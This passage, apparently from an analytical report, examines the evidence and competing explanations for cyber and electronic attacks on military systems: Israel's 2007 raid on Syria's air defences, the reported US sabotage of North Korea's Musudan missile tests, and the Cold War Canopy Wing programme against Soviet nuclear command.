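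The attack starts by locating an antenna. Several aircraft each measure the direction of a transmission, and a companion system combines these bearings to locate the transmitter within a few hundred feet in seconds. Gasparre guesses that Suter narrows this to tens of feet. An aircraft then aims a narrow beam at the antenna. The beam carries signals crafted so that the computer behind the antenna accepts them as data, whereas a jammer would fill the beam with noise.

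That last step is the hard one. A radar receiver passes the signals it picks up to a computer, so signals from outside can reach the software. But the computer normally treats them as measurements of echoes rather than as instructions, so an attacker would need to know of a flaw in how it handles them. Radio links that carry messages between sites look like an easier way in, because the equipment at the other end is designed to read messages and act on them.

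Once inside, the attackers can reportedly both watch and alter what the enemy's operators see. Watching would tell a pilot whether anyone has noticed the aircraft. In the American version, an RC-135, a large surveillance plane, does the watching. To alter what the operators see, the attackers can insert false targets or misleading messages, or take over as the system's administrators and point sensors away from the approaching aircraft. The EC-130H jamming aircraft does this. The Air Force later added a version meant for networks that control fleeting targets such as mobile missile launchers.

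Gasparre concedes that nobody has said definitively whether attackers can take over a network without its operators noticing. By 2007 the United States had at least tested the technology in Iraq and Afghanistan, but most likely against insurgents' communications, a much easier target than a national air-defence system. He also writes, without giving a source, that Israel had built its own version into two Gulfstream business jets.

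Syria's centralised air-defence network would make an intrusion more worthwhile. Its radars reported over dedicated radio channels to command posts, which combined the reports and told missile batteries and fighters where to aim. Such a system lets a battery respond to an aircraft that its own radar has not yet found. But because batteries and pilots depend on the centre, one false message sent from there can mislead all of them, and an intruder who enters at a remote radar may be able to reach the centre if nothing separates that site from the rest of the network. Clarke (2010), who wrote *Cyber War* with Robert Knake, says that American cyber specialists and commandos proposed exploiting the same weakness in Iraq in 1990, by seizing one radar base and sending out a program from it that would crash the air-defence computers all over the country.

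But centralisation also helps a jammer or a bomber. If Israel blocked the main radio channels, remote batteries would have lost their warning without any code entering a computer. A successful intrusion would produce a widespread failure after an attack on one site, but such a failure does not prove that an intrusion happened.

### The kill switch

Another theory is that chips in Syria's radars contained a hidden "kill switch" that a coded signal could trigger. If true, this would be the most important explanation, because an enemy would have planted a flaw years ahead that could make the radars all fail at once.

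The theory began with bloggers, whose speculation Adee (2008) reported in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Adee also reported a separate claim by an anonymous American defence contractor that a European chip maker had built remote kill switches into processors that French companies used in military equipment, so that France could disable the equipment if it fell into hostile hands. The magazine could not confirm this claim, which did not concern Syria.

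The two stories soon merged. Markoff (2009) wrote in *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*, in The New York Times, that IEEE Spectrum had cited a European industry source in raising the possibility that Israel used a kill switch against the Syrian radars. A year later, in *Not the First Cyberweapon*, Markoff (2010) repeated the passage almost word for word, still dating the magazine's report to "last December", but added the word "software" before "kill switch".

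Markoff had one new source, an American semiconductor executive, also anonymous, who claimed direct knowledge that Americans had supplied the disabling technology to Unit 8200. Markoff could not verify the claim. The radars were also Russian-made, so the scheme would work only if someone had put doctored chips into a Russian supplier's products, or into Syria's spare parts, well before the raid.

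### Testing the explanations

The explanations are not exclusive, and Aviation Week's sources combined several. But they imply different experiences for the Syrian crews and different traces afterwards.

| Explanation | What the crews would have noticed | What it could leave behind | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jamming | Noise or false echoes | Recordings made by anyone listening | Makovsky, from interviews with officials |
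| Bombs and electronic attack on one radar site | An explosion, then a wider loss of radar | Wreckage | Unnamed US analysts in Aviation Week |
| Suter-type intrusion | Perhaps nothing | Altered software or records of access | Unnamed industry sources and retired officers |
| Kill switch | Radars failing together | A doctored chip | Bloggers and an unnamed chip executive |

The best argument for an intrusion is the report that the radars went off the air, because jamming does not switch off a radar's transmitter. If American listeners really heard the whole network fall silent, somebody or something must have turned it off. An intruder could have done it, but the Syrian crews might also have shut down their own radars after learning that bombs were falling on a radar site, since some missiles home in on a radar's transmissions. "Off the air" may also have been a loose way of saying that the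 radars could no longer report to anyone.

The jets' success in avoiding detection is also less mysterious than most retellings suggest, because the curve of the earth hides low aircraft from distant radars. Over flat ground, a radar with its antenna ten metres up can detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres from about 425 kilometres away, but one at 60 metres from only about 45 kilometres, which a fighter covers in three minutes. Turkey, whose airspace the Israelis also used, reportedly learned of them only because they dropped fuel tanks there. Turkish officers may have deliberately ignored the jets, as some press reports at the time speculated, but the accounts of the raid do not involve anybody hacking Turkey's radars. Even so, The War Zone considers it unlikely that eight jets could have crossed both countries unnoticed just by flying low. That seems right, and jamming would explain much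 of what low flying does not.

Israel's commanders do not seem to have regarded Syria's defences as their main problem. Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, recalled that he "wasn't worried about operational success" but about starting a war.

Low flying, jamming and perhaps a bombed radar are enough to explain what outsiders know. Israel may well have broken into the network too, but unlike with Stuxnet, nobody has published any code, chip or computer record from Syria's air defences. Those who could settle the matter have had reasons not to. Assad's government claimed that its defences had worked. Israel benefits from its enemies' uncertainty, and Katz reports that its air force opened the electronic warfare squadron to him partly to strengthen deterrence. The American officials who discussed the raid in October 2007 were also complaining that the Pentagon was too slow to field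 such weapons. Assad's government has since fallen, and Israel Hayom's *First footage emerges from destroyed Syrian nuclear reactor* describes footage of the ruins that appeared during an IAEA visit, nineteen years after the strike. Any surviving Syrian air-defence records would be better evidence than anything published so far.

### The empty sky

In the best-known account, Israel made Syria's screens show an empty sky while its aircraft flew through Syrian airspace. It comes largely from Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security. He writes that Israel had put "an image of nothing" on the screens and that the Syrians realised this the next morning. He names no Syrian, official or document as his source for either claim.

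Clarke calls the method "a matter of some conjecture" and offers three possibilities. A stealthy drone might have sent data down a radar's own beam. An agent might have hidden a trapdoor (a few lines of code that let an outsider in) in the Russian software. Or somebody inside Syria might have spliced into a fibre-optic cable. All three are conceivable, but if Clarke knew from a good source that the picture was false, he might be expected to know something about how Israel had falsified it.

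Clarke's version also conflicts with Aviation Week's, although later accounts tend to blend the two. In his version the radars showed an empty sky, so they would still have been transmitting, but the magazine's analysts said that they had gone off the air. Clarke also presents the deception as an alternative to blowing up radars, which would have given away the surprise, whereas the analysts said that Israel first bombed one.

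Sources on the raid repeat one another, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a reference page from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, covers both jamming and Suter and cites many press reports. Its explanation of how Suter works relies on Gasparre, who relied on Aviation Week for what happened in the raid.

### What Israel gained

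At most, Israel blinded the air defences of one country, Syria, for a few hours. The aircraft were away for about four hours and spent only part of that time over Syria. Bombs destroyed the reactor and, if Aviation Week's sources were right, also helped the aircraft get past the air defences.

Syria's secrecy about the reactor had made the raid easier. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* describes how General Muhammad Suleiman, who oversaw the project, hid it even from senior officers and sent orders on paper by motorcycle courier because he feared that Israel would intercept anything electronic. Oleson notes that no anti-aircraft missiles stood near the building, where they would have drawn attention to it. The Israelis therefore had to get past the national air-defence network, but not past defences at the site itself. A retired officer quoted in *Israel's Cyber Shot at Syria*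 (2007) thought that the secrecy had contributed to the raid's success.

The 2007 raid did not give Israel lasting control of Syria's air defences. Israel carried out well over a hundred air strikes in Syria during the later civil war. In February 2018, a month before Israel admitted to the 2007 raid, Syrian anti-aircraft fire hit one of its warplanes, which crashed.

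## North Korea's failed missile tests

It is disputed whether anyone interfered with North Korea's missile tests at all, whereas the dispute over Israel's raid on Syria is only about how it succeeded. During 2016 North Korea tried to launch a new missile, the Musudan, about eight times and succeeded once. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that the United States had been attacking North Korean tests with cyber and electronic weapons, and the Musudan became the standard example of stopping a missile "left of launch", or before it is fired. Nobody has published any code or doctored part from these tests. The case for sabotage rests on statements from unnamed officials and on the failure rate, which is weaker evidence than it looks.

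### What the Times reported

The Times story, which also ran as Anchorage Daily News' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), drew on interviews with officials of the Obama and Trump administrations and on obscure public records. It reported that President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to spoil test launches in their first seconds. He had lost faith in ordinary missile defence, on which the United States had spent $300 billion since the 1950s. The interceptors in Alaska and California had failed in 56 percent of their flight tests, under much easier conditions than those of a war.

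The reporters did not explain how the strikes worked, because they had agreed with the government to withhold details that could help North Korea defeat them. They pointed to the Musudan, which had failed in 88 percent of its flight tests. It descends from the R-27, a Soviet submarine-launched missile that failed only 13 percent of the time, according to Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes*, which attributes the comparison to the Times. The reporters wrote that "by most accounts" the American programme had added to the failures. Its supporters believed that it had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to hit an American city with a nuclear missile.

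The Times was more careful than many who repeated its account. It acknowledged that accidents had destroyed some of the missiles and that North Korea had successfully launched three medium-range rockets in the previous eight months. *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, an April follow-up carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, added that even inside US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which ran the operation, it was nearly impossible to tell whether sabotage had caused a particular failure. Most of the evidence was in pieces on the seabed. If the insiders could not tell which missiles they had brought down, they were probably judging the operation by the same failure rate as everyone else, so their confidence adds little evidence that it worked.

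The journalist Bob Woodward gave a second account in his book *Fear*. According to O'Donnell's *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed*, Woodward described cyberattacks on the "command, control, telemetry and guidance systems" of North Korean missiles before and during test launches, with a "mixed" success rate. His account makes it more likely that the operation existed, although he may have talked to some of the same people as the first account's author. O'Donnell concludes that this record is awkward for American planners, who have counted on similar attacks to blind China's missile forces at the start of a war, because Chinese missiles are much more sophisticated than North Korean ones.

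### Left of launch on the record

American officers had talked openly for years about attacking missiles before launch, without saying whether they had done it. The policy paper that accompanied General Dempsey's 2013 remark on such attacks included a map of a North Korean missile heading for the United States. *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* (Keller, 2017) collects several later statements. In 2014 the heads of the army and navy urged the defence secretary to adopt these "left-of-launch" methods as part of a long-term approach to missile defence. In 2015 Archer Macy, a retired admiral, said of relying on interceptors alone that "we cannot simply play catch". Vice Admiral James Syring, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, told senators in April 2016 that left-of-launch methods could be "game-changing".

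When a Russian reporter challenged Secretary of State Rex Tillerson in April 2017 about American cyberattacks on Iran and North Korea, Tillerson replied that disrupting weapons programmes was a different use of cyber tools from interfering in elections, but he did not confirm that the United States had disrupted North Korea's programme. President Donald Trump, asked on television whether the United States was behind North Korea's latest missile failures, said he would rather not discuss it, "but perhaps they're just not very good missiles".

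The policy has continued under three presidents. A Pentagon official told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2024 that the department was putting more emphasis on electronic warfare and cyber options, including left of launch. In August 2026 the head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, asked for a strategy that treats electronic warfare and directed energy as being as important as interceptors, according to Defense Daily's *Army Needs Comprehensive Missile Defeat Strategy, Rafferty Says* (2026). The United States plainly wants this capability and is paying for it, but that doesn't explain why a particular missile blew up in 2016.

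### Ways to spoil a launch

The Times reported that President George W. Bush had accelerated efforts to get into North Korea's missile supply chain and plant defects in the parts. North Korea did buy parts abroad. At a press briefing by the analysis website 38 North, published as *Newly Revealed Missiles and a Failed Test* (2017), the aerospace engineer John Schilling said the recovered first stage of one of the country's space rockets contained foreign commercial electronics of the sort an auto parts wholesaler might stock. Joseph Bermudez, another analyst at the briefing, mentioned valves and tubing as well. A weakened valve could fail without any cyberattack. Getting defective parts into the missiles would be difficult, however, because North Korean agents bought from many countries through layers of middlemen. A saboteur would have to know which wholesaler was involved and which of its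 parts were going to the missile factory.

Attackers could also target the computers that engineers use to design and manufacture the missile. The malware fast16 falsified simulations of nuclear explosions, and a similar program could mislead a rocket engineer about the stress on an engine. No public report describes such an attack on North Korea. Bermudez thought that attacking the manufacturing process would work better than attacking the missile. He also pointed out that North Korea's latest operating system blocked USB sticks, which had carried malware into isolated networks elsewhere.

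On the test range, technicians use a computer to program the guidance system, and radars track the missile's flight. Schilling considered both to be promising targets. But an attack on either would seldom make a missile explode on the pad. Corrupted guidance data would send it in the wrong direction. Blinding the radar would not cause a failure, but without its measurements engineers would find it harder to work out why a missile had failed, which could be quite useful to a saboteur.

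Attacking the missile in flight is the least promising approach, though it is probably what most readers took "cyber and electronic strikes" to mean. The Musudan uses inertial guidance, which steers the missile using onboard instruments that measure how it turns and accelerates. It does not need an outside signal that a jammer could block.

In *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, an essay for the Nautilus Institute, Schiller and Hayes (2017) argue that some of these guidance systems cannot be hacked. Malware needs a computer that runs software, but North Korea's Scud and Nodong missiles have mechanical guidance much like that of the German V-2 of the Second World War. The Musudan was probably equally safe if it kept the R-27's original 1960s guidance. If North Korea had installed something more modern, the United States would still have needed to learn which software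 it used and get malware into it, and a missile has no USB port or wireless connection through which to do so.

This is a strong argument against hacked guidance, but it covers less than the essay's title suggests. It does not rule out a bad pump or valve, which might well fail in the violent first seconds of a launch, when most of the Musudans failed. The argument about radio may also have a gap. North Korea claimed that its testers had deliberately destroyed a Musudan that broke up in flight in June 2016. If they did so by radio command, the missile had a receiver, which an enemy could in principle have used too. But the claim sounds like an excuse, and a self-destruct device can also work automatically.

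If the United States did sabotage the Musudan missiles, it seems most likely to have done so by tampering with their parts. That method is much older than computers, so the failures would be poor evidence of what cyber attacks can do.

### A hurried test programme

Schilling's rule is that North Korean missiles "always explode the first time" and eventually become 80 to 90 percent reliable. The pattern goes back to the Nodong in the early 1990s, whose tests he thinks involved no computers. The Musudan was also harder to build than its predecessors. Scud-type engines burn kerosene, which limits their performance, while the R-27's engine uses more energetic propellants and is "in general much fancier", according to Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog by arms-control specialists. North Korea had also enlarged the Soviet missile. By June 2016 its engineers had added eight fins around the base, apparently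 because they guessed that their changes had made it unstable.

They had very little time to make such guesses. The second launch came about two weeks after the first, and the missile analyst Tal Inbar points out that the North Koreans had decided on a third before the second exploded. In June they fired two missiles within a few hours, too close together to learn anything from the first. In *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (38 North, 2016), Schilling compared the programme to rolling a die until it gives the desired result, and concluded that North Korea cared more about propaganda than about having a reliable weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union also tested missiles every month or so in the early Cold War, and many of those tests failed.

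He had another reason to doubt that hackers were responsible. Most of the Musudans failed on the pad or seconds after launch, where engineers can see what happened and correct it. A sensible attacker would want failures that are hard to diagnose. Stuxnet's developers, for example, worked hard to make its damage look like wear. This argument is good but not decisive, because the Times reported that Obama's order targeted the opening seconds of a launch.

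North Korea's missile tests have failed less often over time. *North Korean Missile Test Activity Fact Sheet* (2023), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives a failure rate of roughly 50 percent up to 1994, 23 percent from then until 2011, and 15 percent between 2011 and 2023, a period that includes the whole of the reported campaign. Over this longer period, the figures do not show the reversal that the Times reporters described in April 2017. They wrote that countries usually fail often when they start building rockets and then improve, but that North Korea had gone from reliable missiles in the 1980s and 1990s to a string of disasters.

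Jeffrey Lewis, who studies North Korea's missiles at the Middlebury Institute, argued at the time that American hackers, if they were involved, were stopping very few missiles, because 51 of the 66 that North Korea had launched since the start of 2014 had worked. Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, attributes the failures to the number of new designs North Korea was developing at once. If his figures include the eight launches usually counted as Musudans, the other missiles failed only 8 times in 58, or 14 percent.

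That count overstates the case against the sabotage theory because it includes old Scuds, which raise the overall success rate. A chart in NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles* shows that North Korea's older missiles were far more reliable than those still in development. A saboteur worried about American cities would have had little reason to target the Scuds, so the Musudan is a fairer test of the theory.

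### Seven failures in eight

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, lists the launches one by one in CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)*.

| Date in 2016 | Missiles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 1 | Failed at launch |
| 27 April | 1 | Failed at launch |
| 28 April | 1 | Failed at launch |
| 30 May | 1 | Exploded shortly after launch |
| 21 June | 2 | One broke up after about 150 km; one flew 400 km and rose above 1,000 km |
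| October | 2 | Both failed; possibly not Musudans |

The 88 percent figure is rounded from 87.5 percent, or seven failures in eight tests. The one success was partial, since the missile went almost straight up and landed at little more than a tenth of its expected range.

The two October launches may not both have been Musudans. US Strategic Command thought they were, but Lewis saw burn marks at the launch site that were much larger than those from earlier tests. He suspected that at least one missile was a KN-08, an intercontinental design, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08*. Sources also disagree on the dates, with CSIS giving 9 and 19 October and the Alliance 15 and 20 October. Without these two launches, the Musudan's record is five failures in six. CSIS's *North Korea Missile Launch Fails* (2017) reports that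 a missile that failed in March 2017 was probably also a Musudan. Counting that missile and both October launches, the record is eight failures in nine.

How surprising such a record is depends on each launch's chance of failing, *p*. If *p* is the same for every launch and the launches are independent, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches is 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸. The first term covers the eight ways of having exactly one success, and the second covers eight failures.

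| Chance that a single launch fails | At least 7 failures in 8 | At least 5 failures in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (the Soviet R-27) | about 4 in a million | about 2 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 60% | 11% | 23% |
| 70% | 26% | 42% |

The comparison in the top row, which made the story so striking, shows beyond reasonable doubt that the Musudan was a worse missile than the R-27. But there was little reason to expect North Korea to match the Soviet rate, because it had altered the design and its schedule left no time for repairs. North Korea's own missiles had failed about half the time in the programme's early years. For a missile that fails 60 or 70 percent of the time, a run like the Musudan's is unlucky but not unusual.

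If sabotage had raised the missile's failure rate to 90 percent, the chance of exactly seven failures in eight tests would be 38 percent. Without sabotage, the chance would be 20 percent for a missile that fails 70 percent of the time and 9 percent for one that fails 60 percent of the time. The test record is therefore about two to four times as likely under sabotage as under bad engineering alone. This is some evidence for sabotage, but not enough to persuade someone who already doubted the story.

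Even those odds probably overstate the case for sabotage. The formula assumes that launches are independent, but a missile launched before the last fault is fixed is likely to fail again for the same reason. North Korea was also testing several new missiles, and people began asking about sabotage of the Musudan because it kept blowing up. Comparing the Musudan's record before and after Obama's order would give much better evidence, but North Korea first flew the missile two years after the order.

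### From the Musudan to the present

In March 2017, supporters of the sabotage programme claimed it had delayed North Korea's missile programme by several years. That July, North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles capable of reaching the American mainland (Hanham and Ji, 2017, *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next*).

In April 2016 North Korea ground-tested a pair of R-27 engines side by side, which pointed to an intercontinental missile built on Musudan technology. But the missiles of 2017 used another old Soviet engine design, apparently from a parallel programme, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a reprint of a later Times story. One of them, an intermediate-range KN-17 (also known as the Hwasong-12), exploded seconds after launch in mid-April. A month later another KN-17 flew successfully, and its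 re-entry vehicle survived the descent, American officials told NBC News in *That North Korean Missile Really Worked, Say U.S. Officials* (2017). On 28 November North Korea launched the Hwasong-15, which it said could carry a nuclear weapon anywhere in the United States. Kim Jong Un then declared the country's nuclear force complete, according to NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview*.

All this happened within about thirteen months of the last Musudan failures of 2016, faster than outsiders expected. Schilling, who doubted that sabotage explained the failures, had written in June 2016 that he did not expect North Korea to have operational intercontinental missiles before 2020.

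North Korea had meanwhile been moving to solid fuel. A solid-fuel rocket carries its propellant as a block packed into the motor, so crews can fire it at short notice without having to pump liquids through it. By April 2017 some of the solid-fuel designs were doing better in tests than the liquid-fuel ones. They probably also have fewer parts to sabotage, since the motor has no fuel pumps or propellant valves.

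North Korea's missile force is now much larger and more varied. In 2025 it unveiled another intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20. Panda (2026), in *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, considers a manoeuvring missile launched in October 2026 the country's most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20. State media said the missile flew 1,000 kilometres, further than Seoul and Tokyo had reported. According to Yi (2026), in *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense*, North Korea now fires missiles from land, from warships and, by its own account, from submarines. Yi adds that the use of its missiles in Ukraine may have helped improve their accuracy. The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple missiles toward East Sea* (2026) reports that North Korea launched about a dozen short-range ballistic missiles in one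 day in late October. Satellite images suggest that it tested another long-range engine in November, according to Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*.

North Korea might have moved even faster without interference. But a three-year delay would mean that it could otherwise have tested an intercontinental missile in mid-2014, a few months after Obama's order and almost two years before the Musudan first flew. That is hard to believe, unless the earlier sabotage of parts caused most of the delay. More plausibly, sabotage helped end the Musudan's development and set North Korea back about a year on that one design. Even so, American intelligence still counted the Musudan as deployed in 2020, with fewer than 50 launchers.

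A state with several missile projects can withstand the sabotage of one. Bermudez described rival design bureaus in North Korea that compete for the leadership's favour, and a fault planted in one bureau's engine does not affect another's. Defects in parts that every bureau uses could do wider damage, but those parts are often cheap commercial goods, which are the hardest to trace to a missile factory.

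### The uses and dangers of doubt

Sabotage might be worth attempting even if it seldom destroys a missile, because engineers who suspect it whenever a part fails may take longer to find ordinary defects. Kim reportedly ordered an investigation in late 2016 into whether the United States was spoiling his launches, and a hunt for spies followed. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, thought that disrupting the tests would be "a pretty effective way" of stopping the intercontinental programme.

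Lewis and Unal argue that even a bluff about sabotage would undermine North Korea's confidence in its ability to launch. Schiller and Hayes wondered whether officials had leaked the sabotage story partly to cause paranoia and purges in the missile programme. But they also suspected a simpler motive, which was to influence Trump's review of North Korea policy.

Critics argue that a nuclear state that doubts its missiles may become more dangerous. Lewis and Unal warn that in a crisis its leaders may feel they must use the weapons or lose them. Ankit Panda, in *Pentagon's goal of stopping enemy missiles before they're launched*, adds that secrecy makes the problem worse. Bombs on a launch site are obvious, but Kim has no way to know whether covert interference has affected a missile's guidance system, the factory that made it, or anything in between. He might mistake an ordinary malfunction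 at a tense moment for the start of an American attack.

Kim Jong Un could also protect himself by giving field commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with him. That would make it harder to disarm North Korea by cutting its communications, but it would also let more people decide to start a nuclear war. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Fear of bombing and assassination would be reason enough for such a law, but fear of hacking is another reason to keep it.

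The Times reporters noted that Russia and China might feel free to target American missiles in the same way. Some of Trump's officials argued privately that the UN Security Council's ban on North Korean missile tests gave the sabotage a basis in international law. Waxman (2017), in *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems*, suspects that the United States would still think it reasonable to call a disabling cyberattack on its own missiles an armed attack, which would justify force in return. The political scientist Andrew Futter, whom Keller quotes, expects the threat of such attacks to encourage Russia to keep its nuclear forces on high alert. He thinks the effect on China, which has a smaller arsenal, could be stronger.

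The argument for making North Korea doubt its missiles is strongest during development, when a month that an engineer spends looking for a spy only delays the work. In a crisis, doubt might still discourage a leader from starting an avoidable war, but a leader who believes an attack is coming has a reason to fire whatever still works. The United States cannot plant doubts in peacetime and remove them when a crisis begins. Such doubts are also hard to maintain while North Korea keeps launching missiles that work.

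## Attacks on a nuclear rival's command system: a Cold War plan and a wargame

As far as outsiders know, no state has ever disabled a nuclear peer's command system. North Korea's Musudan missiles, even if somebody did sabotage them, were prototypes on a much weaker country's test range. The nearest evidence on attacking a peer comes from Canopy Wing, an American programme of the 1980s that looked for ways to cut Soviet commanders off from their forces, and from a wargame in which 580 people played leaders who had the means to launch a cyber attack on nuclear command or feared one. Neither can show whether such an attack would work, because the United States never fought the war that Canopy Wing was meant for and the wargame was a simulation. They are more useful as evidence of what planners have wanted to do and how leaders might behave if they thought they could disable a rival's command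 system.

### Canopy Wing

Most of what is public about Canopy Wing comes from the other side. An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents on the programme, allegedly from a source in NATO, and Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, quote five of the measures in them:

- short-circuiting communications and weapons systems, with microscopic carbon fibres and chemical weapons among the means;
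- jamming communications immediately before an attack, "thereby rendering a counterattack impossible";
- destroying command centres, including hardened bunkers, with precision weapons;
- using computer-simulated voices to send false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines;
- creating interference with the transmitters of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Voice of America and the US armed forces.

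None of these measures involves changing an enemy's software. The simulated voices come closest, but they deceive the crew rather than alter the machine. Gartzke and Lindsay think that hackers could now do many of the same jobs more quietly and precisely. They may be right, but while Canopy Wing is evidence of an ambition that hackers might share, it is not much evidence that code could fulfil it.

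The bombs on the list were probably essential. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have seriously planned to block Soviet command links without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the links would not have stayed blocked for long. The Soviet Union would have expected an attack and rushed to restore them, changing many of the arrangements that American spies had spent years learning about. The attackers would therefore have had only one chance, and a strong reason to use everything at once.

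American officials had reason to think that a superpower's command system could fail, because they were worried about their own. In 1979 a task group of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, called its warning and communications systems "fragile". Two years later a Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay in contact with their nuclear forces. Both reports listed jamming and sabotage among the dangers. If the Soviet system was in a similar state, Canopy Wing was plausible. But the reports found only that the American system might fail, and an attacker planning a disarming strike needs to be nearly certain that the enemy's system will fail.

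It is also unclear how far Canopy Wing was aimed at nuclear weapons. A 2013 BBC account, preserved in adamfoxie's *A Young,Lonesome, Gay US Airman* (2013), links it to a NATO strategy of jamming the airwaves so that front-line Soviet forces could not send or receive orders. That would have been useful in any European war. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of essays and documents by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, the nuclear historian Nate Jones calls it "purportedly" a research project for a "decapitation" strike, meaning one that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off. Lindsay writes that the programme covered both nuclear and conventional forces. The distinction matters because orders to a tank division and to a missile submarine travel by different routes, and a method that blocked one might have had no effect on the other.

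### The leak

The BBC account names Jeffrey Carney, a US Air Force linguist, as the man who leaked Canopy Wing. Carney served in Germany in 1982 and decided to defect to the East. According to Kidwell's *Jeffrey Martin Carney*, an official Air Force history, a guard at the border put him in touch with an East German intelligence agent, who persuaded him to return to his job and pass on secrets. *Catching an Air Force Spy*, by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes how he copied documents at Tempelhof airport in Berlin and kept spying after the Air Force transferred him to Texas. Gartzke and Lindsay's "NATO source" may be Carney, loosely described, or somebody else.

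Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, did the main research on Canopy Wing and published it in an intelligence journal in 2014. His title calls the programme the war plan that "gave the East Germans goose bumps", and Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials who knew of it as saying that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". The officials may well have been sincere, but spies also have an interest in making the best secrets they obtain sound frightening. Fischer notes elsewhere that East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files just before German unification. The documents are better evidence than an unnamed official's remark to a reporter, but they reached the public through the service that stole them, so scholarly accounts have good reason to use "purportedly" and "allegedly".

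Once Moscow had the documents, it could look for the weaknesses the Americans hoped to exploit and try to fix them. The changes the Warsaw Pact made in these years to its watch for a surprise attack are better documented. In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, announced a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs that the West was about to strike. In 1984 the KGB created a new division with 300 posts to run the programme, and in 1985 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, set up its own system. The list of warning signs eventually grew to 292, including unusual changes in military communications.

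Canopy Wing cannot have prompted RYaN, which began before Carney became a spy. Jones lists it only as one more possible source of East German fear. It would have confirmed what the Soviet leadership already suspected. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without starting a war, though he added that he might be wrong. Fischer thinks RYaN's logic implies a plan to fire first on warning of an attack. If he is right, the fear of losing the ability to retaliate was making the Soviet Union more dangerous. Some of the officers who ran RYaN in East Berlin, however, thought it was a waste of time.

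### Why a hidden advantage is dangerous

The Soviet Union knew about Canopy Wing, but Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about cases in which the target never discovers an attack on its command system.

Their argument starts from the idea that nuclear weapons, unlike most weapons, lose very little of their value when an enemy learns about them. Knowing about a weapon usually helps an enemy prepare for it, but defences against nuclear missiles are poor, and a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital. Nuclear states can therefore reveal their weapons, and they have a reason to, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Even the secretive Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers and let American satellites photograph its submarine bases. Each superpower could see roughly how much damage a war would do, which gave both a reason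 to settle their disputes.

It is hard to make a credible threat with code hidden in a rival's command network, because a vague threat sounds like a bluff and one detailed enough to be believed reveals what the target needs to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when Japan could not warn the United States of what it was able to do without giving the American fleet time to disperse.

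An attacker that gets into a rival's nuclear command system has an advantage that it cannot reveal. The rival goes into a crisis unaware that its deterrent no longer works, so each side thinks the other should back down.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could lead to war. Two nuclear states, A and B, both claim a territory worth 10 points to each. If they fought, A would gain the territory but lose 100 points to B's retaliation, ending with −90. B would do even worse. Both governments know this, so they divide the territory and get 5 points each.

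Now A's hackers plant code that A believes has a 98 percent chance of stopping B's launch order. A's expected loss from retaliation falls from 100 points to 2, so a war is now worth 10 − 2 = 8 points to A, more than it would get from half the territory. A demands nearly all of it. B still thinks A would lose 100 points in a war, so it assumes the demand is a bluff and refuses, and A attacks.

Both would have done better if B had known about the code. B would have given up nine-tenths of the territory rather than fight, and A would have preferred those 9 points to a war worth 8. But if A had proved that the code existed, B would have removed it, and A would have been back to getting half.

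In this example, A prefers war to an equal split only if it is more than 95 percent sure that the code works. If *q* is the chance that it works, war is worth an average of 10 − 100(1 − *q*) points to A, and an equal split is worth 5. If B's retaliation would take 1,000 points from A, which is probably more realistic for the destruction of a few large cities, A has to be more than 99.5 percent sure. Hardly any of the operations in the other cases would justify such confidence.

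Leaders can also cause a war without choosing one. In a nuclear crisis, each side raises the risk of war and waits for the other to give way. If the loss is again 100 points and A expects B to give way four times in five, standing firm without the code is worth −10 points to A on average, so A settles. With the code, standing firm looks better than settling once A is more than 75 percent confident that the code will work. If A is wrong and the code doesn't work, standing firm carries a one-in-five chance of a war in which B's missiles arrive.

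### If the target notices

The outcome changes if B finds something suspicious in its network, and B may also raise a false alarm. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the combinations. Here, A is their attacker and B is their target.

| What B detects | If there is no code | If there is code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | Greater risk of war |
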